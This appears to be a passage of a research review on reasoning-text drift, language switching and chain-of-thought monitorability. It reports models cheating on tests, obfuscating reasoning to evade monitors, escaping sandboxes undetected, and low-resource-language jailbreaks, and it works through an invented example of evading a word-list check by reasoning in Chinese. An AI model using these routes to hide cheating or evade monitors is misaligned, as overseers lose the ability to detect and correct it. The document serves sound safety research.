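Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model's answers improve on a problem that people mostly get wrong, while its reasoning stays the same, it must be writing wrong reasoning before right answers, so its words must have changed meaning. That is true if the reasoning stays the same, but a model can also improve by writing more of the correct solutions that people occasionally write, as in the table. A problem nobody has solved may have no such solution to imitate, but a new proof can still be in plain English.

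They also point out that the theorem does not specify how much drift a useful level of reward requires, and their experiments do not test it. They cite DeepSeek's report that discouraging mixed languages lowered performance, but that loss would also fit the view that mixing raises accuracy.

The theorems apply even less clearly to language switching. In a footnote, Sullivan and Koller doubt whether language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people mix languages too. Even if people never mixed languages, a model that moved half its probability from human-like reasoning to mixed-language reasoning would add only about 0.69 to its drift. The theorems also leave out much of what developers do, such as penalising long reasoning, rewarding a consistent language, or alternating reinforcement learning with rounds of imitation. The first theorem assumes that the reasoning text has no effect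 on training, but each of these practices gives it some effect.

### Tests on small models

The theorems do not predict when drift will happen, so Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that it appears mainly on tasks that are new to the model. If a model can already solve a task some of the time, RLVR only has to make its successful behaviour more common. If it can't, training has to find new behaviour, which may bring new ways of writing with it.

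They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Even these problems are hard for such weak models, so they can serve as a substitute for frontier tasks that needs little compute. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, for 30 runs in all.

To measure legibility, the researchers cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small models guessed the final answer from each fragment without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the original model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong. The table gives the area between the RLVR and fine-tuning curves. Negative numbers mean the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

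| Model | Right before training | Right after RLVR | Right after fine-tuning | Legibility gap | Gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems. Its main fault was that it kept going after answering and made up further questions, so about two thirds of its measured gain came from learning to stop. As the hypothesis predicts, its reasoning was as easy to follow after RLVR as after fine-tuning, while the reasoning of Llama and Gemma, which had more to learn, became harder to follow.

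This evidence is suggestive but has several weaknesses. It compares two kinds of training rather than the same model before and after RLVR, so fine-tuning on tidy solutions could have made reasoning clearer without RLVR making it less clear. The measure also depends on layout, because the answer is hard to guess from a fragment when a solution leaves its last calculation to the very end, even if a person would find the solution easy to read. Only one of the three models was already good at the task, so some other difference between Qwen and the rest could explain the result.

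The drift was also mild. In one example, a Llama model correctly calculated the price of a dog's grooming but labeled it "the cost of the dog". The published examples are clumsy and repetitive, but they are all in English, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about language switching.

In a second test, which bears more on monitoring, Sullivan and Koller replaced the outside readers with the other four runs of the same model under the same training. The RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma followed one another's reasoning less well than the fine-tuned runs did (gaps of −0.17 and −0.09), which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. For Qwen the gap was reversed, at +0.56. The comparison favors the fine-tuned runs, since they were all trained to imitate the same solutions. Still, if the result holds for larger models, a developer can't assume that a monitor will follow a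 model's reasoning just because both had the same training data.

### Illegible reasoning in larger models

Larger models have produced much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, which METR found during an evaluation, with lines such as "Ear illusions." The words are English but have no obvious meaning. Sullivan and Koller also summarise Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025), which examined 14 models. Jose found illegible passages inside otherwise valid reasoning, and removing them lowered performance considerably. This suggests that text that looks like nonsense to people can still help the model. But removing part of a chain of thought might lower performance whatever that part contained.

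The clearest figures on foreign words come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that 0.55% of the coding model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script. That was about 34 times the rate for GPT-5, which was 0.016%. The rate for a version of GPT-5.2 was 0.012%.

Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones in otherwise English reasoning, and that they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The substitutes don't support drift over the view that switching helps, but the loops do, because a model that is repeating itself is probably not choosing words for their usefulness. Apollo also found that the model's rate of covert deceptive behaviour was low and comparable to GPT-5's, so the large increase in foreign script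 did not come with a similar increase in concealment.

The count misses Spanish, German and every other language written in the Latin alphabet. Apollo's tests focus on deception and sabotage, so the rate in ordinary coding could be different. OpenAI does not describe what changed in training between the models, so the increase can't be traced to outcome rewards in particular.

Unplanned switching can have a cause other than drift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a despairing message from someone awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

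Anthropic studied the switch with an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activations in words. By the word "next", well before "vodka", the oracle's description mentioned Russian. A few words later, it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. A separate tool, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, found that a concept for Russia also became active at "next". Anthropic then ran the oracle on five transcripts, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the model represented the language it would switch to long before it wrote anything in it.

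The model seems to have guessed the user's native language and replied in it. Nobody intended this, but loosened writing habits would not produce such a specific inference about the reader. The switches also appeared in replies to users, where developers usually do train the wording. But there are only five transcripts, and Anthropic chose them because the model had switched. Without similar transcripts in which the model stayed in English, it is hard to know how often such a guess leads to a switch.

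Claude Mythos 5 is a better case for drift. For its *System Card* (June 2026) on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic used AI models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from across training. In a few reinforcement-learning environments, long reasoning filled up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The worst was a card puzzle, where most of the model's long attempts near the end of training began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. The published extract mixes card symbols, arrows, skulls and clipped English with one German word, "verdammt" ("damn").

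The model usually returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person, as the drift view predicts. A tool call has to be in the right format to work, and developers train replies to be readable, but outcome rewards don't require either of the reasoning in between.

Anthropic also tested the finished Mythos 5 in about 2,900 simulated sessions, which another model scored. Illegible thinking was clearly more common than in Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Sonnet 4.6. In one session, Mythos 5 put the Chinese word 证明 (roughly "prove") in the middle of an English sentence while looking into apparent tampering with its experiment files. But misleading reasoning was no more common than in Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

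By September, Anthropic's emphasis had moved to a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, which drift does not require. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable the company has tested at this, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about whether drift is what outcome rewards normally produce or the result of particular training choices.

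Those who see language switching as the default argue that when reasoning is readable, training has usually pushed it that way. A developer may reward readability or fine-tune on clear examples. The push can also be accidental, as when a grader meant to judge only the answer also sees the reasoning, or when a new model starts by imitating an older model's readable reasoning. Proponents of this view therefore treat Claude's mostly readable English reasoning as weak evidence of what outcome rewards do on their own, and give more weight to the hard-to-read reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning.

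Sceptics reply that most reasoning models still write recognisable English or Chinese after extensive reinforcement learning. The strangest published text comes from OpenAI's models, especially o3, and more capable models from other companies have written more normal text. This suggests that the cause is something in how OpenAI trained those models. If OpenAI also trained later models on o3's reasoning, the strange text from o3 and those later models would count as only one piece of evidence.

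Sceptics also doubt that terse or mixed-language reasoning is the start of a private language. In DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning about logic puzzles, "dog" sometimes becomes "Dg", which takes two tokens where the full word takes one. An efficient code would not do that, but such abbreviations are common in people's notes. Chinese phrases in English reasoning sometimes contain errors such as 也不知到 for 也不知道 ("don't know either"), where the last characters sound the same and are easy to confuse when typing Chinese by pronunciation. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from people's hurried writing. If so, some switches that look like drift are imitations of how bilingual people write.

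The other side answers that drift does not need a new language. Familiar words can gradually take on new meanings, as they do in a person's private notes, and a monitor would then misread text that looks normal. They say this happened in o3 before safety training, and that the model's well-known repetition of odd words mostly came afterwards. If so, a particular training choice explains the repetition but not the changes in meaning.

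The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain away the other's cases, by attributing readable reasoning to undisclosed pressure or unreadable reasoning to a badly designed run. The evidence so far fits a position between the two. Sullivan and Koller themselves conclude that RLVR allows drift but doesn't necessarily cause it, and in Mythos 5 the illegible reasoning was concentrated in a few training environments. If outcome rewards alone were enough to cause illegible reasoning, it should have been more widespread.

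The direction of language switching is a clue to whether drift or reward caused it. If runs drift independently, they should move in different directions, as the small Llama and Gemma models seem to have done. But the models studied by Li and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues moved mostly towards English, and such a consistent shift towards a language the models handle well looks more like an effect of reward. Drift better explains isolated foreign words in reasoning that was already in English, especially in long or looping passages like those of GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos 5.

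## The view that optimisation finds other languages as a way round checks

If a developer penalises reasoning that admits to cheating, but the cheating still earns reward, training favours any way of writing about the cheating that the check misses, such as using another language. On this view, models should switch towards languages in which the check works poorly, and mainly when their reasoning contains something the check would penalise. Wu and colleagues saw a move towards English, but that doesn't count against this view, because they rewarded only correctness and format and had no penalty for admitting to cheating.

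### How a penalty can favour another language

In the invented example, a model was supposed to write a median function but copied the expected outputs into its code. Suppose it earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if a lexical check finds an English word such as "hardcode" in its reasoning. The model writes eight answers.

| Number of answers | What the model does | Reward | GRPO advantage |
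|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tries honestly and fails the tests | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Cheats and says so in English | 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | Cheats and says so in Chinese | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | +1.73 |

Training raises the probability of cheating with an admission in Chinese and of cheating with no admission by the same amount. The calculation has no term for Chinese or for concealment. The model doesn't need to intend to evade the check, or even know that the check exists.

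GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes. If 1% of cheating answers describe the cheat in Chinese, a group of 16 cheating answers has about a 15% chance of containing one. At 0.01%, the chance is about 0.16%. A model that already mixes languages is therefore much more likely to learn to switch languages to get past a check, but one that writes almost entirely in English will probably first find vague wording or not mentioning the cheat, which also get past a reader who knows every language.

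The size of the incentive depends on the check. If the penalty is λ and the check catches a share c of cheating answers, then moving from English to language L saves a cheating answer, on average,

$$\lambda\,(c_{\text{English}} - c_L)$$

Both catch rates are for the threshold used in training, which would normally be the same for every language. In the invented Thai example from the first section, with one shared threshold, the monitor's catch rate was only 5 points lower in Thai than in English, so switching to Thai raises a cheating answer's expected reward by 0.05λ. But the false-alarm rate was 13 points higher, so switching lowers an honest answer's expected reward by 0.13λ. A model that answered everything in Thai would lose reward unless more than about 72% of its answers were cheating. Below that share, it would gain only by switching selectively, mainly when it cheats.

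So a monitor can have a large invariance gap, 28 points in that example, and still create little training incentive to use the language it handles badly. By contrast, a list of English words catches almost nothing in Chinese and raises no false alarms there, so switching to Chinese avoids almost the whole penalty and adds none to honest answers.

### The language detector that training got past

The closest recorded case involves a check on which language the model writes in. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, published in July 2026, re-ran M-Thinker, an earlier method whose models learned to pass a language detector with text only partly in the target language. The researchers used Qwen base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and maths questions in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

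Two of M-Thinker's rewards conflicted. The detector rewarded use of the target language, while the judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave higher scores to reasoning that aligned with good English reasoning. The researchers think the model used English and Chinese, in which it was stronger, to get higher scores from the judge.

One published response to a Thai question about probability repeatedly switches into Chinese and English, often mid-sentence. The model's final answer was correct, and the detector gave a probability of 0.9999995 that the response was Thai. This kind of detector picks the language that best accounts for the text as a whole and doesn't estimate how much of the text is in that language, so it can be almost certain even when the text is full of other languages.

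The same experiments include runs with and without a language reward, all starting from models already trained on worked solutions in the target languages. The table gives the share of reasoning lines in the target language on a maths test, averaged over the five languages.

| Training | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83% | 89% |
| Reward for correctness only | 1% | 7% |
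| Correctness, plus a small language reward | 93% | 98% |
| M-Thinker (language reward and judge) | 86% | 94% |

Models rewarded only for correctness nearly stopped reasoning in the target language, and mostly switched to English. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for using the right language kept them reasoning in it in almost all cases. This is strong evidence that a small reward in reinforcement learning can greatly change which language a model reasons in, as the evasion argument requires. But the researchers rewarded a particular language on purpose, and the models already knew how to reason in it.

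The detector also worked fairly well when combined only with the correctness reward. The gaming appeared once the model could earn more reward from the judge by using English and Chinese. This fits the argument, although M-Thinker's training may have differed from the simpler run in other ways.

It is unclear how common the gaming was. Most of M-Thinker's lines counted as being in the target language, so the Thai response may be an extreme example. But the line counts also come from an off-the-shelf detector, which can classify a line as Thai even if it contains Chinese words. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, 38.2% of M-Thinker's responses were correct and at least 80% in the target language, but only 22.9% were correct and at least 95% in the target language. For the simpler language reward, the figures were 31.6% and 27.2%. M-Thinker therefore produced many responses with a noticeable minority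 of lines in the wrong language.

The researchers also tested whether their model was gaming their method, which checks each line separately. A model could pass such a check by packing its English into one very long line. Their model's longest lines were longer than usual in most of the languages, averaging 223 tokens in French compared with 184 for the simpler language reward. But DeepSeek-V3 found mixed languages in at most 1.6% of those lines. The researchers don't report the same test for M-Thinker, where it would have shown how much mixing the detector had missed.

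The M-Thinker result shows that training can produce text that satisfies a coarse language check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. Only the model's choice of language went undetected, so this is not a case of misbehaviour getting past a safety monitor.

### What happened when OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts"

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) examines what happens when a monitor for misbehaviour becomes part of the reward. OpenAI trained a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on coding tasks in which it had to make all the tests pass in a partly finished program. The model could do this honestly or by tampering with the tests, and during ordinary training it found two ways of cheating that worked in nearly every task.

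The monitor was GPT-4o, which OpenAI simply prompted to look for cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, the paper behind the post, that it was effective even though it was a weaker model than o3-mini.

OpenAI then trained one version with a penalty for reasoning that set off the monitor and another without the penalty. The penalised model cheated less often and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. In the published examples, the unpenalised model's reasoning includes a plan to skip all the tests. The penalised model's reasoning begins with "Nothing problematic here" and goes through several innocent-sounding repairs, after which the model edits a test so that it always passes. The monitor could not detect that edit because OpenAI gave it only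 the reasoning in this experiment.

This is good evidence for the general argument, since the two runs differed in the penalty and the missed cheating went up. It provides no evidence about language, because OpenAI does not mention other languages and the penalised example is in English. One odd phrase in the example, "Depurate differently", may come from the Spanish *depurar*, "to debug", but one word in one transcript could easily be an accident.

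The choice of monitor may explain why the model ended up with innocuous wording. GPT-4o reads many languages, so it would probably have flagged an open admission in Chinese or Spanish too. Training against a weaker monitor, such as a word list or a small classifier trained on English, could have a different result.

Reasoning can also become less informative when nobody penalises it directly. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) cites Drori and colleagues for cases where developers supervised only the outputs. It also cites Skaf and colleagues (2025) for the finding that penalising the content of reasoning can lead to obfuscation.

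There appears to be no public record of a frontier model switching languages because of a monitor. The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning don't count as a case, since OpenAI did not link them to any check. The lack of a known case is weak evidence either way. OpenAI says it is committed to not optimising its frontier models' reasoning text directly, so its models should have had little of the training that would produce such a switch. To find one, someone would also have to compare language use with and without the check.

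### Can a model choose the language of its reasoning?

A model might also switch languages without any such training. If, after training, it inferred that a monitor was checking its reasoning, it could deliberately write the revealing part in a language the monitor handles poorly. To do this, the model would need a goal it had reason to hide, some knowledge of the monitor's weaknesses, and enough control over its reasoning text to exploit them. Researchers have mostly tested the last of these.

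In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that this control was poor. OpenAI gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were failing but continued anyway. Telling them they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly.

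This result counts against deliberate evasion, but not against training selecting for other languages, which doesn't require the model to control its reasoning. A model that cannot follow an instruction to avoid a word may still stop using that word after thousands of updates that penalise it. OpenAI similarly warns that optimising the reasoning directly could make it harder to monitor, even if the model's control over it stays low.

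OpenAI's published examples also include no instruction about language, and language is one of the easier things for some models to control in their reasoning. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 questions with instructions about how to reason. On average, the models followed 15.6% of the instructions, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the final response. None reasoned entirely in capitals when told to. But DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time, and all six models followed more than 27% of the language instructions.

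The lower scores overstate how well the models followed the instruction. The requested language was English in 14 of the 52 language questions, so a model that ignored the instruction and always reasoned in English would score about 27%. This doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's perfect score. Its training included a reward for language consistency, which may have helped, though that reward was for matching the language of the prompt, not for following an instruction.

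Other models do much worse. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) included writing the reasoning in Spanish among its eight tests of control. Qwen3 and OLMo models scored near zero on Spanish and the other style tests, even after seeing an example. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, improved noticeably with examples.

Van Deventer and colleagues traced much of the failure to the first word of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B and OLMo almost always begin with "Okay", and that word kept more than 98% of the probability even when an instruction ruled it out. Their reasoning broke a rule such as "write only in Spanish" immediately, and usually continued the way it began. When the researchers changed the opening, the models followed many of the instructions far more often. Low scores may therefore understate how much control a model has later in its reasoning.

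A model could hide one step in Spanish after writing "Okay" and several paragraphs of ordinary English, as in the median example. None of the tests described in these three studies requires a switch partway through, so they don't measure the kind of control that would be most useful against a monitor.

A model's control over language may also be a poor guide to its tendency to conceal. Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models and found that those better at adding content or changing style, including writing in Spanish, were often easier to monitor. On a test of whether a monitor could identify the physics theorems a model had used, all six measures of these skills correlated positively with monitorability (0.29 to 0.74), while skill at avoiding a given word correlated negatively (−0.55). These correlations are tentative, because there were only twelve models and many monitorability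 scores were bunched near the top or bottom of the scale, but they suggest that leaving things out is a greater concern than changing style.

### Control is improving, mostly in leaving things out

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and typically more so when their reasoning was longer. In March 2026, OpenAI reported another reassuring result, in which one small OLMo model's control over its reasoning fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. That reassurance weakened in November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The effect evidently depends on the training. OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor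 through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Yong and colleagues tested whether more control over reasoning makes it less revealing. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 15,000 maths problems whose reasoning another model had rewritten in the voices of different characters. The training included no examples of evasion and no monitor. They then gave the trained model a main task and a hidden side task, and asked GPT-5.5 to look for the side task in the trained model's reasoning.

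Their measure of monitorability multiplies the share of side tasks the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. The score fell from 0.94 for the original model to 0.68 for the trained one, and to 0.22 when the researchers told the trained model to hide the side task. If the false alarm rate stayed near the researchers' 5% target, the monitor caught roughly 99%, 72% and 23% of side tasks.

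The model usually hid a side task by not mentioning it. This worked less well when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning. When the model was not told to hide the side task, monitorability on physics side tasks fell by 0.16 if the model could solve them without written reasoning, and by 0.07 if it could not.

That limit suggests that another language would be most useful for evasion when a model has to write out the steps of its cheating, because it might write them in a language that the monitor reads badly. A model that can cheat without writing anything down gains little from switching languages. The protection from hard tasks therefore depends on the monitor being able to read whatever the model writes. Yong and colleagues did not test this, since their monitor was a strong, recent model.

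The latest evidence comes from AISI's pre-release tests, where some of the weakening that Taylor and colleagues reported in December was faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. The article also reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

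AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor did not read the models' reasoning, so the language of that reasoning could not have affected the result.

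Developers' own findings also support this view. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier versions, and that OpenAI found a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. In AISI's tests, Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

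These results show models getting better at omitting content and at working without writing things down, and sometimes writing less when they know about a monitor. None of the results concerns which language the models reason in. A model with those abilities may have less use for another language, so worsening monitorability does not by itself make language switching a more likely cause. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

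### An experiment that would separate evasion from drift

To find out whether checks cause switching, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without a check in the reward. The tasks should include a known way to cheat, and hidden tests should identify cheating from the model's code, since its reasoning may not reveal it. One group would have no check, another a penalty from an English word list, and another a penalty from a monitor that reads every language well. A fourth group could receive the same number of penalties at random, to show the effect of penalties unrelated to wording.

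| Comparison | If switching gets past the check | If switching is drift or helps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English word list against no check | More switching, mainly when cheating | About the same amount of switching |
| Multilingual monitor against no check | Little or no extra switching | About the same amount of switching |
| A separate multilingual reader on cheating that the word list missed | Catches many cases written openly in another language | Finds few such cases beyond those in the runs without a check |

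Let s be the share of attempts that contain a language switch. The extra switching that belongs specifically to cheating is

$$E = \left(s^{\text{cheat}}_{\text{check}} - s^{\text{cheat}}_{\text{none}}\right) - \left(s^{\text{honest}}_{\text{check}} - s^{\text{honest}}_{\text{none}}\right)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the word list raises the share from 6% to 31% among cheating attempts and from 5% to 8% among honest ones. Then E is 25 − 3 = 22 percentage points. Drift alone should leave E near zero on average, because it should affect cheating and honest attempts about equally. Individual runs can drift in different directions, so each version would need several runs. The cheating attempts might also be on harder problems, where models mix languages more anyway, but subtracting the results of the runs without a check removes most of that difference.

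The separate multilingual reader is needed because a model can get past a check by leaving its cheating out of its reasoning. If the penalty leads to more missed cheating and this reader can't find it either, the model has learned to omit the cheating or disguise it in the same language, as seems to have happened in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. The reader should also play no part in training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which tries to make reasoning easier to monitor, uses a similar separation, with one Qwen model providing the training judgments and three other models doing the testing. One of those three is also a Qwen model, though, and may miss some of the same things as the training judge.

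*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) goes further and leaves monitor feedback out of training, so that the model doesn't learn to evade a particular monitor. That is a sensible precaution for a model people will use. An experiment on evasion has to train on monitor feedback, which is a good reason to run it on small models that nobody will deploy.

The result would depend on the model. One that already mixes languages, such as QwQ-32B-Preview, would produce many switches for training to reinforce, whereas one that writes only English might learn to stay silent before it tried Chinese. As an easier first step, OpenAI could count language switches in the transcripts from its 2025 runs, if it still has them. But GPT-4o reads other languages too well for that experiment to have created much pressure to switch, so finding no difference would be little evidence about weaker checks.

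## How well safeguards and graders work outside English

Switching languages weakens a check only if the check misses things in other languages that it would catch in English. Researchers mostly test this by sending chat models harmful requests in many languages and counting how often the models comply, or by asking language-model judges to assess the same answer in many languages and comparing the verdicts. Judging is closer to what monitors and graders do, but the research on harmful requests goes back further and shows how much has changed since 2023.

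### Harmful requests in other languages

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 papers selected from about 1,500, cites these results and concludes that models are still less safe in low-resource languages. But several of the attack success rates it quotes are for GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5, so they are a poor guide to current models.

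Machine translation alone now gets harmful requests past models' safeguards much less often than it used to. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sent 47 harmful requests to seven models in English and in machine translations into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to 17% of the Zulu requests and 13% of the Swahili ones, and no other model exceeded 10% in any language. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found a rate of 83% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili, using the larger dataset from which the 47 requests came.

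Longer conversations drew harmful replies far more often, including in English. With 55 conversations per language, the average rate of harmful replies was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. When native speakers corrected the translations and carried on the conversations themselves, the average across the five languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor.

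Their data don't really support that. The English rate rose by 15 points with no translation involved, more than the rates for Zulu (13), Xhosa (12) and Swahili (1), though less than the rate for Afrikaans (20). Human skill at conversation could explain most of these increases. The two averages also seem to cover different models. Each automated rate matches a whole number of conversations out of 385, which is 55 with each of seven models, but the human sessions used only three models and left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven. Better translation probably helps, but it is hard to tell by how much. All seven models were also at least a generation old when the study appeared in May 2026.

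### Fewer refusals, but not many more harmful replies

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering English and seven African languages. Its 543 requests per language consist of translations of standard harmful requests, versions adapted to African settings, and requests that people in Nigeria wrote from scratch. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which are off-target replies that neither help nor refuse. The table shows some of the newer models and the average for all 16 models. The African figures leave out Xhosa.

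| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
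| DeepSeek-3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, harmful replies barely increased outside English. Refusals fell by 15 percentage points, but off-target replies replaced nearly all of them. Results varied widely between models, even those from the same company. On the 100 directly translated requests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave harmful replies to 2% in English and 58% in Yoruba. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 2% and 7%.

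The small average increase may be misleading because it relies on GPT-4.1 to judge replies in these languages. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six languages label a total of 1,500 replies from five models. The speakers' majority label was "harmful" for 33% of the replies and "refused" for 35%. In the main results, GPT-4.1 labeled on average about 18% of the same models' replies harmful and 66% refused. The 50 requests used for the human check could be unusually hard. But if they are typical, GPT-4.1 counted many replies as refusals that native speakers did not, and the true rate of harmful replies in African languages is well above 17%. The check did not include English, so GPT-4.1's error there could be larger or smaller.

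GPT-4.1 agreed with the speakers on 80% of replies in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic, and 65% overall. Newer judges did only slightly better overall, with Gemini 3.5 at 70% and Claude Opus 5 at 68%. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from replies that are hard to classify in any language.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a newer model than those tested, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests. But an overall rate can stay high even if a model does badly in a few languages, as the results for the two Claude models in the table show.

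### Why the gap exists

The usual explanation is a lack of data. Lemofouet and colleagues point to the small share of pretraining text in low-resource languages, the shortage of preference judgements by native speakers, and the poor transfer of safety training from English. Guardrails trained on text from a particular region tend to work better there than English-centred ones, which supports this explanation. Safety training also seems to be fragile. The review cites work by Upadhayay and Behzadan, who found that fine-tuning a model on a new language could make it less safe even when all the new text was harmless.

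A bad translation can make a model look safe. In Marx and Dunaiski's automated conversations, Xhosa and Zulu had the lowest rates of harmful replies but more irrelevant or nonsensical ones. The models had apparently failed to understand the requests rather than refused them. Marx and Dunaiski report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between measures of translation quality and success in getting harmful replies. Correlations that high are implausible for individual conversations, which either succeed or fail, so they probably compare averages for four or five languages, too few to rule out other explanations.

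A safety score can get worse because a model's language skills improve. Akinode and colleagues found an example in Amharic, where Grok 4.3 gave off-target replies to locally written requests far less often than Grok 3, but gave harmful replies slightly more often.

Amharic may also illustrate a problem with how models split words. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually keeps common English words whole but may cut a word in another script into many fragments. A sentence in that script then takes more tokens than its English equivalent and may be harder for the model to understand, an effect known as the "token tax". Amharic has roughly as much training text as Hausa, but it uses the Ge'ez script, while Hausa uses the Latin alphabet. On the locally written requests, GPT-5.2 gave off-target replies 31% of the time in Amharic and 8% in Hausa, with similar rates of harmful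 replies. Akinode and colleagues suspect the script caused the difference, but Amharic is the only language in the test with a non-Latin script, so something else unusual about it could be the cause.

Part of the gap appears even when all the requests are in English. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful replies to 2% of the standard requests but 11% of those adapted to African settings. The adapted requests are not exact equivalents, since they contain more names and detail. Still, a test built from word-for-word translations of English requests will miss failures that depend on local subject matter.

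### Do judges give the same verdict in every language?

Researchers usually measure a judge's consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which treats each language version as if a different person had rated it:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P is the share of language pairs in which the verdicts match, averaged over all items. P_e is the share that would match by chance, given how often the judge uses each verdict. The score is 1 if the verdicts always match and 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance.

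*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, as judges on tasks covering 25 languages. The models' verdicts agreed poorly across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3. Neither larger models nor models trained specifically for many languages were reliably more consistent. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports similar values for its unmodified judge, from 0.20 to 0.55 on six datasets.

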